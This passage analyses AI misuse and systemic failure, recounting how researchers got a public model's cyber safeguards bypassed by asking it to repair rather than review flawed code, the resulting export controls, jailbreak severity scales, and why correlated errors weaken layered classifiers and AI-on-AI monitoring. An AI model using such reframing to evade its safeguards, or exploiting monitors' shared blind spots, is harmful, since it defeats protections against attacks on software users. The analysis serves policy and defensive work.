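A 6% success rate would still be useful to a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies with little extra labour. The range results therefore support the premise about scale more strongly when the harm is many moderate losses than when it is a single catastrophic one. Breaking into one ordinary company would rarely cause a billion dollars in losses or injure fifty people. An attacker would need to breach a more important target, such as a hospital network or a supplier whose software thousands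 of companies run, and such targets often have better defences.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government treated a jailbreak as a danger to national security. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep that ability from the public.

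Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their report and described the experiment in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked the models to fix it instead. Through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

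On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. In a statement that day, the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes the statement at length.

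The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable's classifiers already blocked many probably innocent requests because Anthropic had deliberately set a wide margin of safety. Users had complained about this from the start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

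### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials said that the breach was serious and that Anthropic would not treat it as such. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave Fable's users access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is right, anyone could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

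Officials also thought Anthropic had ignored a new executive order on AI security. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* explains that the company released Fable before the government had set up the body that could have reviewed it, although the review was meant to be voluntary. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had not refused to fix anything, and that officials, without giving details, had first asked it to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

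Anthropic's main defence was that the technique provided almost no capability beyond what was already available. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

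Moussouris went further and denied that it was a jailbreak. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her view that the researchers had used the model for work that defenders need. More than 100 security experts and executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The technique probably does count as a narrow jailbreak under the definition used elsewhere, because it got the model to do something its safeguards were set to block, but that does not establish whether it was dangerous.

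The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers produced. Anyone with access to the other models can repeat Anthropic's comparison, and the officials quoted in the press gave no technical evidence for the claim of full access. Anthropic also reports that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic has the most to gain from that report, and it also gave Moussouris the Amazon findings.

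Weaker models could find these particular flaws, which were mostly easy or already known. The comparison doesn't show what Fable would have found if someone had used the same technique on unfamiliar software with flaws that only the Mythos model can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws. Testers could check this by using the technique on software with difficult, unpublished flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models. If the jailbroken Fable did no better than Opus 4.8, the government's account would be wrong.

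The open letter from Anthropic's defenders argued that the company's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, while Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model. If Anthropic is right, a complete bypass of Fable would provide real uplift, and the officials had reason to fear one even if Amazon hadn't found one.

The repair did little to reduce what an attacker can do. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. An attacker using the Amazon technique therefore gets roughly the same help from this older model. The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests from programmers.

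### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the dispute arose because the government and the company had no common way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a very similar system. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* describes the system's four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

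| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it throughout | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
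| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Raters add the scores to get an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. Without that limit, a simple, well-known trick that achieves nothing new could get a high rating because everyone can use it.

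The Forum's baseline and the one in Anthropic's draft both change as technology changes. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding's capability gain was zero and its rating would be at the bottom of the scale. If the account in Fox Business is right, the gain was close to 3. A common scale would therefore have shown both sides which measurement could settle the argument in June, perhaps before the government ordered a shutdown, though the scale alone would not have settled it.

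The moving baseline can also hide how much several models add together. Suppose five companies release models that can do the same dangerous thing, each with safeguards that someone can break. Every jailbreak then scores low on capability gain, because the attacker could have broken one of the other four models instead. Each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds little, even though the five models together have added a great deal. The problem is a practical one, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking the weakest of four leading models costs about $58. A regulator would need to compare the jailbreak with other tools on the market, as the Forum does, and also compare the whole market with that of an earlier year, as OpenAI does by using the tools of about 2021 as its baseline.

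The Forum's system is also limited to cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. In the meantime, the Forum advises people not to rely on the system.

### Defending the model or defending the target

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model, close to the target, because nobody can judge whether an output is safe without knowing how someone will use it. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as a legitimate one, because the harm lies in the link or in who sends it. The model doesn't have that information, but an email provider can check both.

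The Amazon case fits their argument. The owner of a program and a thief can make the same request to repair it, and the repair shows both of them where the flaw was. Anthropic also writes that whether security work is legitimate or harmful often depends on who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier with access only to the conversation must either let some attackers through or block many defenders. Downstream defences also work against attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

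The argument is less convincing for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed help with a chemical weapon. Blocking them does little harm to ordinary users, and a model needs little context to recognise them. Downstream defences may also be weak or slow in such cases, and nobody can reverse the release of a disease the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

Defenders of strong safeguards can accept that open models will catch up, perhaps within the four to eight months that AISI's sources estimated, and still value the delay. How much the delay achieves depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. Then

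share repaired after t months = 1 − 0.9ᵗ,

which is 34% after four months and 57% after eight. If they repair only 1% a month, eight months brings them to just 8%.

Time to adapt therefore helps more in some fields than in others. Software companies can fix flaws within days, and the same AI models can help find them if defenders get access first. This was the reason for giving Mythos 5 to selected partners, but the suspension in June took the model away from defenders too. In biology, new vaccines, better ventilation and disease surveillance can take years, so a delay of a few months helps little unless the work is already under way.

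A skilled team can break even strong safeguards in hours or days, so safeguards mostly delay people without that skill. They may give defenders no extra time against capable states and criminal groups. But these groups also tend to have more of the other means an attack requires, so a jailbroken model often adds less to what they can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is largely compatible with the argument for delay, since a delay is useful only if someone builds downstream defences in the meantime. The two differ over where to spend additional money. Records of how quickly hospitals, utilities and software suppliers repair newly discovered flaws would help decide this. If repairs speed up whenever a company restricts a powerful model and gives defenders early access, stronger safeguards are giving defenders useful time. If the repair rate stays the same, the money would do more good in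 the hospitals and utilities themselves.

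## How separate failures become one large failure

Most of the failures described so far would do limited damage on their own. They could still cause a catastrophe if a failing system has great authority, if many systems share the same flaw, or if one failure sets off others faster than people can respond. All three possibilities support the argument's fourth premise, about the scale of the harm. Shared flaws and fast cascades also support the third premise, because a shared flaw may disable a system's safeguards along with the system, and a cascade may be over before anyone can intervene.

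### Authority, shared flaws and cascades

The damage a failing system can do depends mainly on what it is permitted to do, as with a hijacked agent. A system that only gives advice can have nearly as much authority as one that acts if people almost always accept its advice.

A common-mode failure happens when several components fail at once from one shared cause. Suppose ten banks can either buy the same fraud detector, which misses 1% of new kinds of fraud, or each build their own, which misses 2%. Buying the shared detector halves the average damage, but one new kind of fraud in 100 then works at all ten banks at once. If the banks build separate detectors that fail independently, the chance of that is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. Every bank has a good reason to buy the shared detector, and no bank could see the danger to all ten from its own records. An attacker could also create a shared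 flaw by poisoning a model that many companies use.

In a cascade, each failure causes others. If one failure causes r further failures on average, and r is below 1, the expected total is

1 ÷ (1 − r).

If each failure causes an average of r further failures, and r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − r) failures, including the first. That is 2 failures when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9. If r exceeds 1, as it would for a successful self-copying prompt, failures can keep multiplying until few vulnerable systems remain. Speed also matters because operators need time to respond. If the number of failures doubles every second, one failure becomes about 1,000 in ten seconds, when an operator may still be reading the first alarm.

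### What three safeguards are worth

Many companies rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule. If the safeguards miss an attack with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, and they fail independently, then

P(the attack succeeds) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

Suppose a chatbot has refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in a million (0.01³) gets past all three.

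Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all three share, such as poor coverage of a rare language. Those misses coincide, so 0.5% of attacks get through because of that weakness alone. The remaining misses add almost nothing:

0.005 + about 0.005³ ≈ 0.005.

That is one attack in 200, about 5,000 times as many as before, even though each layer still misses only 1% of attacks when developers test it separately.

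A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the rate at one in 200, however well it performed against other attacks. A crude layer that missed 10% of attacks but did not share the weakness would cut the rate to one in 2,000. Dung and Mai (2025) argue similarly about research in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they say that a less reliable safety technique is often worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions.

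Developers can test for shared weaknesses by attacking the whole system rather than one layer at a time. If one attack in 200 gets through, 600 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that succeeds. The results apply only to attacks like the ones tried.

Dung and Mai also considered whether seven techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under seven general conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions. This was a theoretical judgement, and they did not measure how often the techniques fail together.

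### Language models that make the same mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that sharing an algorithm can leave everyone collectively worse off, even if it is better than any alternative each firm has, because all the firms make the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues showed in 2022 that separately deployed models can also repeatedly give the same person the same decision. They attributed this to shared components, which tend to make models produce the same results.

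*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two later papers studied groups of more than two models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers.

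| Study | What it counted | Measured | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both models err | 60% | 33% if models pick wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models, more answer options | Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 13% if models pick wrong answers at random |
| Kohli, nine models | Items on which all nine err | 5.1% | under 0.1% if errors are independent |
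| Chen, 67 models | Problems on which all 67 err | 5.2% | 2.3%, calculated from correlations between pairs |

Chen's result matters most for safeguards, because it suggests that testing models two at a time underestimates how often all of them fail. But it depends on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

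effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In Kohli's main test, the correlation ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Copies of a single model add even less independent information. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

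The newest models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well one model could monitor another. If two models each err on 8% of cases, then

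P(both err) = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048.

The monitor would therefore catch only about 40% of the other model's errors, although it is right 92% of the time overall. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, so a small model that is right only 66% of the time would catch about 55% of the leading model's errors. But it would flag about a third of the correct decisions, compared with 3% or 4% for the stronger monitor. The correlation of 0.56 comes from 400 comparisons, and at the low end of its range the two monitors would catch about equally many errors. The estimate is also only a guide because choosing between two answers is different from watching an agent at work.

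Errors shared by several models do more harm if the people who use the models start making the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three companies' models made forecasting errors with an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. Part of that correlation comes from measuring each error as the forecast minus the outcome, since by that measure three forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The study also looked for signs that skilled human forecasters had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. It found none, but its data had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its best estimate.

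### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used, accounting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard, and the calculation counts the shared failure as question difficulty. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, they seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only as the team added other companies' models. The researchers could not tell whether hard questions or shared weaknesses explained the failures. Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the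 two by using small open-weight models to measure difficulty. This left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and slightly lower on another, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the correlation.

An attack that gets past three classifiers does the same harm whether it is hard to recognise or exploits a quirk in their training, but the cause affects the remedy. If the classifiers fail together because they were trained similarly, a differently trained model could catch the attack. If the attack is hard for any model to recognise, only another kind of check will help, such as a limit on what the system can do.

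Raghavan has also become more cautious about criticizing monoculture in general. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it raises the risk of the same people being shut out of every job or loan, and warn against a quick analogy with crops that all succumb to one disease. Their argument concerns fairness and the quality of decisions, so it does less to address the worry about catastrophe, which is that many systems could fail on the same day.

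### Four failures without machine learning

Earlier automated systems show how failures grow and what stops them. Machine learning played no known part in the failures in the four cases below, so the cases are not evidence of how often AI systems fail.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles. Ground radar never detected any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The case shows the value of having a person who can check a warning against other information. War might not have followed even if Petrov had reported an attack, because senior commanders and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to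 retaliate.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 despite human supervision, killing three airmen. The software had used fixed rules to classify the aircraft as enemy missiles. The operators had very little time, and most of their information came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a cascade. An investment firm's program was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and almost $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared. The fall ended after the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and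 prices largely recovered within about twenty minutes. Lasting losses were far smaller and fell mainly on people who had sold at the bottom. A British trader later admitted placing large fake orders to move prices, including on that day, although experts dispute how much they contributed to the crash.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. That is more than five times California's threshold for a catastrophe, although the law counts damage to property and might exclude lost business. An ordinary programming error caused the crashes, although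 CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks.

The 2024 losses show that a shared flaw can cause catastrophic damage without an attacker or a system that chooses its own actions. The cases also show that the best way to stop a failure depends on its speed. Petrov had minutes to use his judgement, but the futures exchange needed an automatic pause in trading. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file within an hour and a half, which was too late for the computers that had already crashed.

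### Banks and markets

Banks have begun to give AI systems some authority to act. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, called for new controls on AI agents. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that firms already use these agents for fraud detection and customer service. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* also lists payment processing as a use.

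The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). According to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*, the committee did not think that firms were yet using AI in ways that endangered the whole financial system, which is evidence against treating finance as a current example of premise 4.

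The main worry about trading is that similar systems will do the same thing at the same time. Bank of England officials warn in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would make a fall in prices worse. If a drop made every model sell, prices would fall further and trigger more selling, as in the cascade formula. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations of such "herding". Exchanges can halt trading automatically within seconds, so markets are better able to stop a cascade than most systems. But a halt does not fix a bank's lending model, and if many banks' models assess borrowers inaccurately in a recession, nobody may notice for months.

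Separate systems can also fail together because they share a supplier. The Corporate Law Journal reports that three cloud companies provide 73% of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use. An outage at one of them could stop several banks' systems at once, even if the banks use different models.

Outsiders can supply inputs to some of these systems. Customers and suppliers send documents that a bank's agents read, which makes prompt injection possible, and anyone who trades in a market can influence the prices that trading programs respond to. Officials now seem more worried about attackers who use AI. In July the Bank said that advances in AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial firms to make sure they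 could recover from an attack and that their most important suppliers could withstand one (FSB, 2026).

According to The Asian Banker, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight, which point banks towards using AI to monitor AI. That may be the only practical way to check millions of payments, but it is then important for regulators to ask how strongly the monitor's errors correlate with the agent's. If a bank buys both systems from the same supplier, it may get much less protection than the monitor's test score suggests.

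### Power grids and military decisions

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power when rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another, which raised the voltage further. The final collapse took less than a minute, and power was not fully restored until the next day. AI played no known part. The devices that disconnect generators and lines to protect them follow fixed rules and act too fast for anyone to overrule them case by case.

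Machine learning has less direct authority on the grid, where its main established use is forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A bad forecast usually leaves hours in which to start other power stations, but shared errors could use up the reserves. Suppose ten regions each have a typical forecast error of 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is

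√10 × 100 ≈ 316 megawatts.

If all ten regions use the same model and it errs in the same direction everywhere, the errors add up to 1,000 megawatts. An operator who planned reserves for independent errors would have less than a third of what was needed.

An attacker might be able to tamper with the weather data behind a forecast, but breaking into the grid's control systems would do more immediate damage. Hackers broke into such systems in Ukraine in December 2015 and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which a fully automated grid might not allow.

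In military decision support, AI sorts intelligence or suggests targets and plans, and an officer decides. The Patriot incidents show that this decision can be little more than a formality. An officer who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI may shorten the time available for a response and make failures harder to correct. It calculates risk as

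risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

and warns that AI may increase all three at once. If each rose by half, the risk would be more than three times as high. For military and nuclear-related uses, it recommends independent review, records of what the system did, and tests of how people actually work with it. The report draws on workshops with over 300 participants and had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. It is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often such systems fail.

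An enemy may find it hard to break into a military network, but he controls much of what its sensors detect and can use decoys, camouflage or false signals. This gives him some of the same opportunities as the researchers who put stickers on a stop sign. The greatest danger would be a false warning of nuclear attack. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't settle how much those humans may rely on AI to determine whether an attack is under way.

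### Whether failures can be kept local

Diversity is one of several protections that can keep a failure local even when the systems themselves are brittle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing different models made software more reliable, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the errors had been independent.

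Isolation can protect many computers from a shared failure. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, because the others did not run the company's software. A company can get some of this protection by sending an update to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest. Human checks also help when the person has time and a separate source of information, as Petrov did.

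A market can also correct some herding. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, shipping agents running on language models made very similar choices on the first day. Whether they kept doing so depended on the market's institutions, including how prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices.

Critics reply that competition erodes these protections. Companies want the most accurate model, and Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models share the most errors. A weaker, different monitor costs money and raises more false alarms, so managers will be tempted to remove it. Rewarding models for being different may not help either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment in which people learned to make different choices when that was better rewarded, while language models kept making similar choices.

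Speed creates similar pressure. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order will lose to one that doesn't, and a military commander may fear losing to a faster enemy in the same way. Casper and Mindermann report that leading AI developers are already increasingly using AI to oversee their own AI systems, including in safety tests, and that people may therefore struggle to verify the oversight.

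The reply is strongest against protections that each company pays for and can drop on its own, and weaker against rules that bind everyone. An exchange's automatic halt stops every trader at once, so no trader loses business by accepting it. A regulator could likewise require banks to test and report how often their agents and monitors fail together. Such tests can be cheap. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270, though a test of a bank's own systems would need realistic cases and cost more. Such rules work less well between rival states, which have no common regulator.

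Casper and Mindermann's report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including multi-agent stability and interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent while it is running. Some of the ten are well established, but researchers are still studying the practices for systems of many interacting agents.
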